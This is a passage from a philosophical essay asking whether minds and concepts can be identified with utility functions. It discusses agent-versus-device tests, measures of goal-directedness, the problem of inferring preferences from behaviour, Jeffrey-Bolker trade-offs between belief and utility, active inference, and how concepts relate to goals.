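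Requiring the utility function to be simple makes the claim testable. Suppose a commuter always turns left at the church, and one morning that road is closed. The simplest policy that fits her past behaviour predicts that she will still try to turn left. The simplest goal that fits it, getting to work, predicts that she will find another route. In a forum debate, a defender of utility theory argued that assuming simple goals and beliefs leads to different predictions from assuming simple policies. He expected simple goals to do better for people in unusual situations who have time to think. His opponent replied that many people follow rules such as never lying, which are simple as policies but complicated as utility functions, because the function has to score the person's own acts in every situation. For some people and some behaviour, then, the claim is probably false.

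A commenter on Udell's essay raised a different objection, using the example of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The commenter thought one could probably find a fairly concise energy function whose minimisation reproduces the network's calculations. An energy function assigns a number to each state of a system, and minimising it is equivalent to maximising a utility function with the signs reversed. But this function would be about the network's weights and activations, the numbers stored and computed inside it. One would learn little from it about the goals of the characters the model plays, or about the model's long-term behaviour. The commenter also expected that approximate energy functions could be shorter than the full policy, so a stricter standard of simplicity wouldn't help.

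Udell largely accepted this. He replied that he wouldn't be surprised if some compact theory in an unfamiliar mathematical vocabulary predicted everything a human brain does. If he had such a theory and could use it, he would probably model people that way. Since he has no such theory, he models them as accumulating familiar things such as money and prestige. His answer implies that simplicity alone can't identify what a system wants. The observer also has to supply a list of things that a system could want, and the function has to be about those things.

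### A test for agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we can work out what a system will do from physics, or we can take the "intentional stance" and treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He thought the intentional stance was justified when it helped us predict the system. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this into a calculation. It defines a device as a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent as something we describe by the function it optimises. The calculation starts with a 50% probability for each and uses Bayes' rule to update on the system's behaviour.

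They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. An agent tries to reach one of the four balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The researchers then moved the triangle in various ways and calculated how surprising the moves were under each description. Lower numbers mean less surprise:

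| Movement | As a device | As an agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| To the blue balloon, in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Forward, turning at walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

These numbers are on a logarithmic scale, so the gap of 6.85 for the magenta balloon means its moves were over 900 times more probable under the agent description. The gap for random movement is small enough to leave an 8% probability that the triangle is an agent. The triangle that turns at walls behaves much like the robot vacuum. A simple reflex explains its moves better, though one could also say it wants to avoid walls.

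Here the hypothesis that something pursues a goal can fit its behaviour worse than a rival hypothesis does, so it isn't empty. But this is only because Orseau and colleagues allowed just four goals. If they had included trivial utility functions, some goal would have fitted the circles perfectly. They also tested a path that heads for one balloon and then switches to another. Their ordinary agent model did worse than the device model, but a version that allowed occasional changes of goal did much better than either.

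The researchers also describe a general form of the test that considers every possible program and gives longer ones a lower starting probability. If the test ignores computing time, the list of devices includes a program that can run any agent, so describing an agent as a device never takes much more information than describing it as an agent. If the test penalises devices for computing time but doesn't penalise agents for planning, everything may end up looking like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a larger penalty on complicated goals. For example, the weight of a goal that takes 10 bits to describe would fall from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. Choosing such a penalty is legitimate, but no observation of the system can show which penalty is correct. The researchers call the resulting probability subjective, and hold that every physical system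 can be described as either an agent or a device.

### Measuring goal-directedness

A more recent measure gives degrees of goal-directedness instead of sorting systems into two categories. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) count a system as directed at a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimises that function predicts its behaviour better than chance.

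In their main example, a mouse can smell whether a piece of cheese is to its left or its right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. To avoid assuming that the mouse is perfect, the researchers consider a whole range of models, from random movement to flawless pursuit, and choose the one that predicts best. In this case, it's the model that gives an 80% probability to moving towards the cheese. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model assigns to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same average for random guessing:

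(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A positive affine transformation of the utility function leaves the score unchanged, as it should. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score is high when either success or failure is unlikely to be an accident.

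MacDermott and colleagues write that any measure of goal-directedness must avoid the trivial result that every policy maximises some utility function that "overfits" to its behaviour. They let the investigator choose which variables the function can depend on, and they exclude the system's own actions because including them would give every deterministic policy the highest possible score. For this reason, they say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very insightful.

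The measure gives the same results as before for the vacuum in the cupboard. If the function depends only on the next reading, the best model must assign turning the same probability after *clear* and after *bump*. The vacuum turns half the time, so this model can't beat random guessing, and the vacuum scores 0. If the function also depends on the last reading, the vacuum scores 0.69. Leaving out the actions makes no difference in the second case, because the readings reveal them.

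The researchers also tried the measure in a simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. As they made the goal area bigger, the best policy's score for the intended goal fell, because the goal became easier to reach. But the score stayed high when they searched for the utility function that best fitted the agent's behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest squares of the goal area, so it looked as if it wanted only those squares.

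Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that problems like this are unavoidable. It's unclear whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, or whether legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy it. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and it's hard in general to tell a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it. Their other examples involve choices that make no difference. If there is no cheese, wandering about is as good a way to pursue it as any. If every path leads into a black hole, a mouse will end up there whatever it does, and whether that counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how one sets up the model. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

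This conclusion is compatible with most of what MacDermott and colleagues say, since they describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. The measure can still be useful, because two people who agree on the variables can calculate the same score and find out that one of them was wrong about the mouse. But Rajcic and Søgaard undermine the idea that "this system maximises a utility function" states a fact about the system alone.

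Another test is whether a system adapts when its circumstances change. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out that anything maximises a constant utility function, which gives every outcome the same score. They write that such a model makes no false predictions, but no "non-vacuous predictions" either. Their definition of a non-trivial agent therefore requires its policy to differ between at least two settings of the rest of the system. Suppose we move the vacuum to a room where going forward leads to clear readings and turning leads to bumps. A robot that adapts to get clear readings would switch from always turning to always going forward. The vacuum would keep the same fixed responses, so it isn't a non-trivial agent. As worded, the definition excludes systems that never adapt but still allows the constant function. A robot whose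 policy changed erratically from room to room would qualify, because any policy maximises a constant function.

### Utility functions as a language

A framework can be useful without being testable. Nobody can refute the system of latitude and longitude, but people can use it to make specific, testable claims about where things are. Tyler made a similar case for utility functions. When the post's author asked him for an example where wrapping a model was useful, he answered that a common form helps in proving general theorems and comparing different kinds of agent, such as humans and machines.

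The trivial functions don't provide this benefit. Comparing the vacuum's trivial function with a person's just means comparing their policies, with a column of ones and zeros added. Comparisons are informative when the functions cover the same outcomes and omit most of the detail of the behaviour, as Maya's three numbers for Athens, Bergen and Cardiff do.

Orseau and colleagues give a good example of the language at its best. Part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a neural network that can play well by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. "It wants to win at Go" is much shorter, and it lets someone who knows the game predict that the network will avoid obvious blunders. This description is useful even if the network contains nothing like a utility function.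 By contrast, saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, but Newton's laws do.

A precise language may crowd out a more accurate one. In the forum debate about simple goals, the defender of utility theory argued that it wins by default, because nobody has worked out a formal theory of goals in the everyday sense. His opponent compared utility theory to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied only observable behaviour, which was more formal than the everyday understanding of minds but less correct. The opponent considered utility theory useful as a secondary perspective but misleading as the main one.

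Agents can also be described in other formal languages. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents two views of the agent, one as a utility maximiser and the other as an "active predictor". It says that "goal" and "belief" still need precise definitions. In the meantime, it notes, researchers can track agency without specifying what a goal is, by measuring how difficult a task an AI system completes about half the time.

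Describing an agent with a utility function assumes very little about the agent, and it is a mistake to treat that choice of language as a discovery. Shah argued that the existence of such a function doesn't imply that the agent will gather resources. That conclusion would require showing that intelligent agents maximise simple functions of the world around them, and Dewey's proof gives no reason to think they do.

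## Whether a utility function determines a mind, and a mind a utility function

If a mind is a utility function and nothing more, minds and utility functions must match one to one, apart from positive affine transformations, which change only a function's scale. The claim therefore fails if two different minds can share a function, or if one mind fits two functions that differ in more than scale.

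### From the function to the mind

Suppose two chess players both score a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and care about nothing else at the board. One is a beginner who often misses simple threats. The other is a grandmaster who remembers thousands of positions and calculates ten moves ahead. These scores don't distinguish the two players, even though they notice different things, have different beliefs about the position and play different moves.

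A defender of the specification claim would reply that the beginner isn't an ideal reasoner. Two ideal players looking at the same board would have worked out every consequence of every move, so they would agree about it completely. If they also wanted the same result, they would have nothing to disagree about.

This reply no longer covers any real chess player, since nobody has worked out the whole game. It also leaves the word "ideal" to account for most of the mind, because a perfect player differs from a beginner by an enormous amount of correct calculation, none of which is in the utility function. Even perfect players could differ, since many positions have several winning moves, all worth 1. One player might always choose the quickest win and another the first winning move in alphabetical order, and the function would score both the same.

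Gillis argues in Human Iterations' *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) that some utility functions might not belong to any working mind. The essay responds to the thesis that a mind's values and its intelligence can vary independently. He points out that some functions do not "coherently map onto the physics of our universe". For example, chemists once believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and a function that scores the world by how much caloric it contains has nothing to measure. Gillis thinks a system with a function like this wouldn't process information in a meaningful way, let alone achieve its aims, so it's useless to call it a mind.

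Gillis asserts this without proving it. A machine with a utility function for caloric might still learn accurate physics and discover that no action produces any. But the identity claim faces a problem whether or not he is right. If the machine has a mind, most of that mind comes from something other than its utility function, and if it doesn't, a utility function can exist without a mind.

Gillis also argues that a mind can outlast its values. His argument concerns ontological crises, in which a mind changes its ontology and has to work out what its old values mean in the new one. For example, someone who has devoted her life to saving souls might stop believing in souls. Gillis thinks most people survive such changes because they never had one fixed utility function. The same person weighs things differently when getting coffee in the morning and when walking around campus in the evening,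 and all these versions of the person react to the news separately before their conclusions merge. He infers that if this loose structure is the only way through an ontological crisis, any mind capable of pioneering science must be open to changes in its values. But he doesn't rule out a machine that translates its old utility function into new terms. His description of people is more plausible than his claim about all such minds, and if it's correct, people keep their minds while their utility functions change.

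### From behaviour to the function

The claim also requires a mind to determine a utility function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer who knew exactly what a person would do in every situation could infer what that person wants.

They divide the person into a reward function R, which scores each action in each state, and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and all their biases. The observer knows only the resulting policy, π, and has to find a planner and a reward function that fit it:

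p(R) = π

A chess player who makes weak moves could be trying to win and planning badly, or trying to lose convincingly and planning well. More generally, any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that returns that policy whatever reward function it receives.

The robot vacuum shows how different the answers can be. Let R be its trivial utility function:

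| Reading | Action | R | −R | What the vacuum does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *clear* | forward | 1 | −1 | yes |
| *clear* | turn | 0 | 0 | no |
| *bump* | forward | 0 | 0 | no |
| *bump* | turn | 1 | −1 | yes |

A planner that maximises R produces this behaviour, in which case the vacuum gets what it wants at every step. A planner that minimises −R also produces it, but then the vacuum gets the worst available result at every step. So does a planner that ignores rewards and just follows the vacuum's rule, in which case the vacuum could want anything or nothing.

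The change of sign also applies to people. Someone who loves chocolate and is good at getting what she loves behaves exactly like someone who hates chocolate and is good at getting what she hates. Watching her in more situations wouldn't show which one she is, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer can predict everything she does.

Udell's proposal to favour simple utility functions works better if one assumes that the agent pursues its function competently. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't select the right answer when competence is also unknown. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that outputs both. If the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long, any pair that fits her must take nearly as many bits, because applying the planner to the reward function recovers the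 policy and takes very little code. But with a few lines added to the policy's program, one can also write down a maximiser of some reward function R, a minimiser of −R, or a planner that ignores rewards. These pairs are therefore about as simple as possible. A sensible description, in which she likes chocolate and has certain biases, is probably longer, and reversing the signs of both its planner and its reward function hardly changes its length.

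The argument depends on a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number are short. One could invent a language in which the sensible description is a single symbol, and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible description is longer than the trivial ones.

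Their evidence for the conjecture is that human irrationality is very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full description of a person would have to say how strong this effect is for her, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, both across and within cultures, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. A division of someone's behaviour into desires and mistakes therefore contains information about whoever made it, as well as about the person.

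A machine that tries to serve someone by working out what she wants could serve her badly if it gets the division wrong. A policy's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best possible policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, for every policy the machine could follow, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible. If the machine's only evidence is her behaviour, it can't rule out that function.

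People do attribute desires to each other, though, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people can't have learned these from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few will be enough for a machine to infer the rest.

Their result leaves open whether inspecting the agent would reveal its reward function. The vacuum contains a rule and no rewards, which favours the planner that ignores rewards. Inspection might still not distinguish a maximiser of R from a minimiser of −R. Engineers treat maximising a reward and minimising a cost as the same task, and nobody thinks a machine is miserable because it stores costs. The two descriptions refer to different minds only if the reward function represents something besides its role in choice,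 such as the satisfaction Jevons thought people feel. On Samuelson's view, they are two notations for one agent. The sign would still matter for helping someone, because a machine that took −R from the chocolate lover's description and maximised it would keep chocolate away from her.

### Trading beliefs for utilities

An observer who assumes perfect rationality faces another ambiguity, because beliefs and utilities can compensate for each other. Suppose Maya is deciding whether to stay in or go for a walk. She thinks the chance of rain is 0.2. Staying in is worth 10 to her if it rains and 5 if it's dry, so its expected utility is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.

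Now suppose that she thinks the chance of rain is 0.5, and that staying in is worth 4 if it rains and 8 if it's dry. The expected utility is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8, which is also 6. To get the new utilities, we multiply the old ones by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for rain and by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for dry weather. If we do the same for every act, all the expected utilities stay the same:

| Act | Utility if rain, dry (probabilities 0.2, 0.8) | Utility if rain, dry (probabilities 0.5, 0.5) | Expected utility in both cases |
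|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in | 10, 5 | 4, 8 | 6 |
| Go for a walk | 0, 7 | 0, 11.2 | 5.6 |

In general, P is the original probability of each state and Q is a new one, which must be above zero wherever P is:

Σ P(s) × U(s, a) = Σ Q(s) × [P(s)/Q(s) × U(s, a)]

Maya would make the same choices in both cases. But the two utility functions differ in more than scale, since one assigns a higher utility to staying in when it rains than when it's dry, and the other does the reverse.

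Utility is state-dependent if the value of a consequence varies with the state of the world. Savage's probabilities are unique only if we rule this out, which is sometimes unrealistic. For example, $1,000 may be worth less to someone who is too ill to spend it. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler give axioms within Savage's framework for preferences that depend on events in this way. The probabilities in their representation are not unique, so they add an economic argument for treating one set of them as the person's own.

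Edward Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that two representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent, for instance if they represent a person's degrees of belief very differently. So there can be a fact about whether Maya thinks the chance of rain is 20% or 50%, even if her preferences fit both. This is surely right. Someone who thinks rain is unlikely would be more surprised by it, and would give a different answer if a friend asked for a forecast. One could treat the answer as another act and rescale its utility too, but that is a good reason to use evidence other than choices, not to think that her beliefs have no definite content. However, once we allow Maya to have beliefs as well as preferences, we have given up the identity claim.

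Gaps in someone's preferences make the utility function even less definite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in holding that rational preferences may be incomplete, as long as the gaps could be filled without violating any other requirement of rationality, such as transitivity. If there are several ways to fill them, each can produce a different utility function.

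### Jeffrey and Bolker's theory

Jeffrey's theory, in *The Logic of Decision*, makes the mixing of beliefs and utilities easier to see. Savage keeps acts, states and consequences separate, whereas Jeffrey replaces all three with propositions and treats a preference as a preference for one item of news over another. To prefer sun to rain is to prefer the news that it will be sunny to the news that it will rain. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true.

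Every proposition has a probability P and a desirability D. If A and B can't both be true, the desirability of learning that one of them is true is an average, weighted by their probabilities:

D(A or B) = [P(A) × D(A) + P(B) × D(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

An agent can therefore have a value for every item of news without calculating those values from a utility function over complete outcomes.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which pairs of functions represent the same preferences in this theory. Let the desirability scale be 0 for news that tells the agent nothing. We can then replace P with P × (1 + cD) and D with D/(1 + cD), for any number c that keeps all the probabilities positive. The following table does this with c = 0.25 for someone who expects sun, cloud or rain:

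| News | P | D | New P | New D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.25 | 2 | 0.375 | 1.33 |
| Sun or cloud | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.875 | 0.57 |
| Cloud | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cloud or rain | 0.75 | −0.67 | 0.625 | −0.8 |
| Rain | 0.25 | −2 | 0.125 | −4 |

Both versions rank the news in the same order, but one describes somebody who thinks sun and rain are equally likely, and the other somebody who thinks sun is three times as likely as rain but minds the rain more. This transformation is the mathematics behind Nesov's observation about mixing beliefs and values.

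The mixing has limits. With c = 0.25, news with a desirability of −5 would get a negative probability, so c must be smaller if anything is that bad. If desirability has no limit in either direction, c must be 0 and the probabilities are unique. A discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions this solution, as well as the option of adding judgements about which of two propositions is more likely. In the example, judging sun and rain equally likely rules out every value of c except 0. Adding that judgement makes the function unique again by including a belief that doesn't come from the agent's preferences.

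### Turning preferences into probabilities

If beliefs and utilities can mix, one might try to remove utilities instead of beliefs. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes what an agent wants as a probability distribution. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) specifies an agent by two models. The prediction model gives the probability of each course of events given how the agent acts. The preference model assigns high probabilities to the courses of events the agent favours. The agent acts so that its predictions come close to its preferences.

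A simple formula converts utilities into a preference model:

P*(s) = e^(βU(s)) / Z

Here β is a positive number that sets how sharply the agent distinguishes good states from bad ones, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Maya's utilities for Athens, Bergen and Cardiff were 1, 0.7 and 0. With β = 1, they become probabilities of about 47%, 35% and 17%. These probabilities measure how well each city suits her, not how likely she is to go there.

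When an agent can observe the state of the world directly, the theory tells it to minimise a quantity called expected free energy:

G(a) = −H(a) − Σ P(s | a) × ln P*(s)

H(a) is the entropy of the possible results of act a, which is larger when the results are more spread out. Substituting the formula for P* shows that the agent maximises β times its expected utility, plus H(a). Between two acts with equal expected utility, it therefore prefers the one whose results are more spread out.

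So positive affine transformations can now change what an agent chooses. Suppose Maya can choose between a certain week in Athens and an even chance of Athens or Bergen. With utilities of 1 and 0.7, Athens scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.85 plus an entropy of 0.69, so an active inference agent takes the gamble. On the equivalent scale of 15 and 12, Athens scores 15 and the gamble scores only 13.5 + 0.69 = 14.19, so the agent chooses Athens. An expected utility maximiser would choose Athens on both scales. The preference model therefore specifies how much preferences matter compared with entropy, which a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function doesn't.

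If the agent can't observe the world directly, it also avoids ambiguity. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of a person who has lost their keys at night and looks first under the streetlight, where they can at least see whether the keys are there. The theory thus gives agents a reason to gather information without a separate reward for curiosity.

Da Costa and colleagues write that active inference "englobes" the principles of expected utility theory. They also claim that any reinforcement learning algorithm that meets the theory's assumptions can be rewritten as active inference. In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Kuhn (2025) tests whether expected utility is just a special case of active inference. One of his examples is a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a penalty in the other. The agent has two moves and can use one to look at a cue that reveals where the reward is.

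Supporters of active inference had used this maze to argue that expected utility maximisers don't care about information. Kuhn finds this unfair. If the agent can't leave an arm after entering it, guessing has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, while looking at the cue first guarantees a reward of 1, so any expected utility maximiser that plans both moves will look at the cue. In the version by Da Costa and colleagues, the agent can leave the wrong arm, so guessing yields a total reward of 2 or 0, and looking at the cue yields 1. An agent whose utility is proportional to reward is indifferent, but one whose utility rises more slowly as the reward grows will prefer the cue. Economists have used such utility functions to represent risk aversion since the eighteenth century.

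Kuhn's other example is a paraglider choosing between two mountains. She has a 60% chance of reaching the top of the lower one, which is 1 km high, and a 40% chance of reaching the top of the higher one, which is 1.5 km high. If she fails, she ends up in a chasm, which is worth 0. The expected height is 0.6 km for both, and Kuhn's active inference agent is indifferent. Expected utility maximisers can prefer either mountain, depending on their attitude to risk. This example is less convincing as an objection to active inference. The entropy is the same for both mountains, so a preference model based on a risk-averse utility function would make the agent choose the lower one too.

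Kuhn then connects expected utility theory and active inference by limiting how much an expected utility maximiser can deliberate. The agent starts with default probabilities and is penalised for moving away from them, depending on how much information the change requires. When the agent can observe the state of the world, it behaves exactly like an active inference agent. When it can only infer the state, the two behave slightly differently. The two theories are therefore closely related, but Kuhn doesn't think that either simply contains the other.

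The charge of tautology also applies to active inference. Da Costa and colleagues start with a probability distribution over everything that the agent and its environment will do, and interpret part of that distribution as the agent's preferences. In the cupboard, the vacuum's readings are certain to alternate between *clear* and *bump*, so on this interpretation it prefers them to alternate. Whatever a system reliably brings about counts as what it wants, much as Dewey's function gives 1 to whatever the agent does. A researcher can avoid this by fixing the preference model before looking at the behaviour, as Kuhn does in his examples. The testable predictions then come from the particular model, and the general theory is a language for writing such models.

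Active inference also needs more than one component to describe a mind. Da Costa and colleagues use both a prediction model and a preference model, so two agents could have the same preference model but different prediction models, as Ana and Ben did.

Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to do independent research, has tried to combine expected utility theory and active inference in a proposal he calls coalitional agency, which he describes as a rough sketch. He treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents that cooperate, and wants the theory to apply at every scale, from the parts of a mind to groups of people. Drawing on both theories, he asks how several utility maximisers could make decisions together and how several predictive models could share control of one agent. He thinks a mind without such parts would not be robust in difficult domains, particularly those that require it to invent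 new concepts.

A critic objected that these coalitions would be unstable, because the members could pick a leader at random, which would give the coalition a single utility function. Ngo's defenders can reply that this loses most of the benefit of cooperating. If two members each get 1 when they lead and 0 when they don't, a random choice gives each an expected 0.5, while a compromise might give both 0.8. Some coalitions might still collapse, as some democracies become dictatorships, but others could outcompete those that do. The critic also complained that the idea needs much more mathematics before it counts as a theory, and this is harder to answer at the moment. If Ngo is right, a mind has many utility functions and many sets of beliefs, rather than one of each, plus a method of settling disagreements.

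### Whether every mind has beliefs and values

All these theories assume that one can divide a mind into beliefs and values, even if the boundary between them can move. Members of a forum debated whether this is true of minds in general, using the Roomba, a robot vacuum, as their main example. One suggested that Roombas and amoebas are minds without a clear distinction between beliefs and values. They process and respond to signals, but a Roomba lifted off the floor will keep spinning its wheels as if it were cleaning.

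Another member thought it was easy to separate the Roomba's values from its beliefs, saying that it values clean rooms and has beliefs about things like whether it has just hit a wall. A Roomba owner replied that this confuses the machine's purposes with those of its designers. He granted that his Roomba had the purpose of removing heavy dirt, because it had a sensor for heavy dirt and would go over a dirty patch until the dirt was gone. But it couldn't detect whether a room was clean, and stopped only when its battery ran out or he switched it off. He proposed finding a machine's purposes by disturbing something and seeing whether the machine acts to restore it.

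People can also work in vain without knowing it. One member imagined a man who looks for misprints in an encyclopedia for an employer who gave a false name, never reads the man's emails and will never pay him. The man makes no more progress towards his goals than a Roomba in the air. According to a reply, he differs from the Roomba because he would investigate if someone told him about the deception, and then change his behaviour. A "superRoomba" might similarly suspect that it was off the floor, test this with its motion sensors and find a way back down. The floor would end up clean whatever tricks people played on it. One can imagine a long series of slightly better Roombas between the ordinary one and this one, so having beliefs and values seems to be a matter of degree.

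A defender of utility functions argued that separating an agent's values from its beliefs shows which part of the agent is fixed and which part the environment can change. His opponent answered that no part of a living thing is fixed, and asked the defender whether his utility function had changed in the past ten or twenty years. A third person thought the separation was useful only for systems that can do many different things. People can act in so many ways that knowing what someone wants narrows the possibilities considerably. A thermostat has only a few responses, so it's easier to learn them directly than to work them out from a goal.

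Beliefs and values can seem hard to separate even in a sophisticated mind. One member described an AI whose sole aim is to gather correct information about something. However sophisticated it is, every change in its beliefs changes how well it is achieving its aim. But one can still state its utility function in a sentence that contains nothing the AI has learned. Two copies of it that studied different libraries would have the same utility function and very different beliefs.

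## Whether a concept can be a utility function

A utility function for a whole mind leaves out what the mind knows. The claim that a single concept is a utility function looks more promising at first, because computer scientists already write concepts as functions.

### Concepts that return 0 or 1

In lecture notes on machine learning, Riddle (1998) describes a concept as a subset of a larger set of objects or events, or as a Boolean-valued function over that set, which returns 1 for true and 0 for false. In a dining room, *chair* returns 1 for each chair and 0 for the table, the lamp and the cat. Concept learning means inferring such a function from examples. A program given a kitchen chair and an armchair labelled 1, and a stool and a bench labelled 0, might infer that a chair is a single-person seat with a back. It would then return 1 for an office chair that wasn't among the examples.

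A program can maximise this function like any other. If it maximises *chair* when picking one object from the dining room, it will pick a chair. A utility function normally scores outcomes instead of objects, but we can turn *chair* into one that does by giving 1 to every outcome in which the program ends up with a chair. We could also give 1 to every outcome in which at least one chair exists, or in which everything is a chair, so the same concept can produce three very different goals.

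Programs that made plans usually treated a goal as a condition that each possible state of the world either satisfies or doesn't. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) worked out how such goals relate to preferences. They treated a proposition as the set of outcomes in which it is true, and asked what an agent must prefer for a proposition γ to be its goal. The simplest answer is that there are only two outcomes, γ and not-γ, and the agent's utility function gives γ the higher number. A Boolean function over outcomes would then already be the utility function for a goal.

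Wellman and Doyle reject this answer, using the example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey might get bananas only after a very long wait, or slip on a peel along the way. It might also get no bananas but win the lottery ten years later. Many outcomes with bananas are therefore worse for the monkey than many without them, so a function that gives 1 to every outcome with bananas and 0 to every outcome without them misdescribes what the monkey prefers.

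Their own definition compares outcomes that are otherwise alike. Let r stand for everything about an outcome apart from whether γ is true. Then γ is a goal if, for every r that is possible both with γ and without it:

(γ, r) ≿ (not-γ, r)

Having bananas is a goal for the monkey if, given the same wait, the same peels and the same luck in the lottery, it never prefers not having them. The goal is strict if the monkey also prefers having them in at least one such case.

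This definition doesn't restrict what γ is about, so any concept can supply a goal. One could build an agent that prefers, other things being equal, that there be more than a thousand paperclips, or that the number of cows in Wales be prime. This shows that every concept can appear in a goal, but not that every concept is itself a goal. It is still the best result available to someone who thinks concepts are utility functions.

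In another of Wellman and Doyle's examples, someone prefers to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and not to wear one otherwise. They also want their dog to be free of fleas. If we describe outcomes by whether the person is wearing the coat, is out in the rain and has a dog with fleas, neither wearing the coat nor leaving it off is a goal, because the preference depends on the rain.

Now suppose we describe the same outcomes by four propositions: the person is wearing the coat, the dog has no fleas, the person is wearing the coat away from the rain, and the person is without the coat away from the rain. Away from the rain, putting on the coat changes the last two propositions as well as the first, so we can't change the first while keeping everything else equal. That leaves only comparisons in the rain, where the coat is better, so wearing it now counts as a goal. The person's preferences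 and the concept of a raincoat are the same as before, so whether the concept yields a goal depends on which other concepts we use to describe the rest of the outcome.

### Different concepts, same preferences

The definition of a strict goal excludes complete indifference. Indifference suggests an argument, which Wellman and Doyle don't make, against identifying concepts with utility functions. The concept *identical to itself* applies to everything, so as a utility function it gives 1 to every outcome, while *round square* applies to nothing and gives 0 to every outcome. Although the concepts differ, an agent that maximised either function would have no reason to prefer any outcome to any other.

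The two functions differ only by a constant, so each is a positive affine transformation of the other, and they represent the same preferences. If concepts were utility functions, these would be the same concept. But one applies to everything and the other to nothing, and nobody who understood both could confuse them. Negation raises the same problem. Negating a preference would reverse its ranking, but reversing indifference leaves it unchanged, so *identical to itself* and *not identical to itself* would also be the same concept.

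A defender could dismiss these as freaks. Among concepts that return only 0 or 1, they are in fact the only ones that collapse into each other like this, since any other two such functions rank at least one pair of outcomes differently. Concepts that come in degrees collapse much more easily. Suppose two engineers give three bridges a score for how well they fit the concept *safe*, and call a bridge safe if it scores above 0.5:

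| Bridge | Asha's score | Tom's score |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Steel | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Rope | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Tom's scores are Asha's minus 0.6. The two sets of scores are equivalent as utility functions, so Asha and Tom would make the same choice between any two bridges or any two gambles over bridges. Yet Asha thinks all three bridges are safe, and Tom thinks none are. Without gambles, only the order of the scores matters, so scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 would also count as the same function. But an engineer who gave those scores would trust only the stone bridge.

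The natural reply is to keep the original numbers and forbid rescaling. This separates Asha from Tom because 1 now means that the concept applies, 0 means that it doesn't, and 0.5 is the boundary. These numbers contain no information about what anybody prefers, so the function has become a classifier, and calling its output "utility" adds nothing.

Even the original numbers don't distinguish every pair of concepts. On a flat surface, a triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, so *equilateral triangle* and *equiangular triangle* return the same number for every figure. A student can have both concepts and still need a proof that they apply to the same triangles. This is a problem for any theory that reduces concepts to their outputs, not just one about utility.

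A better defence is to score the mind's answers instead of the things it classifies. Let C be a concept, and let U give a utility to each answer about a thing x:

U(x, answer) = 1 if answer = C(x), and 0 otherwise

*Identical to itself* now corresponds to a preference for always answering 1, and *round square* to a preference for always answering 0. Asha and Tom also differ, because they want to give different answers about the same bridge. So this version avoids the collapse, but it does so in the same way that Dewey's construction fits a utility function to any policy. The formula works for every concept C because it contains C, so it can't explain what C is.

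### Describing, wanting and combining

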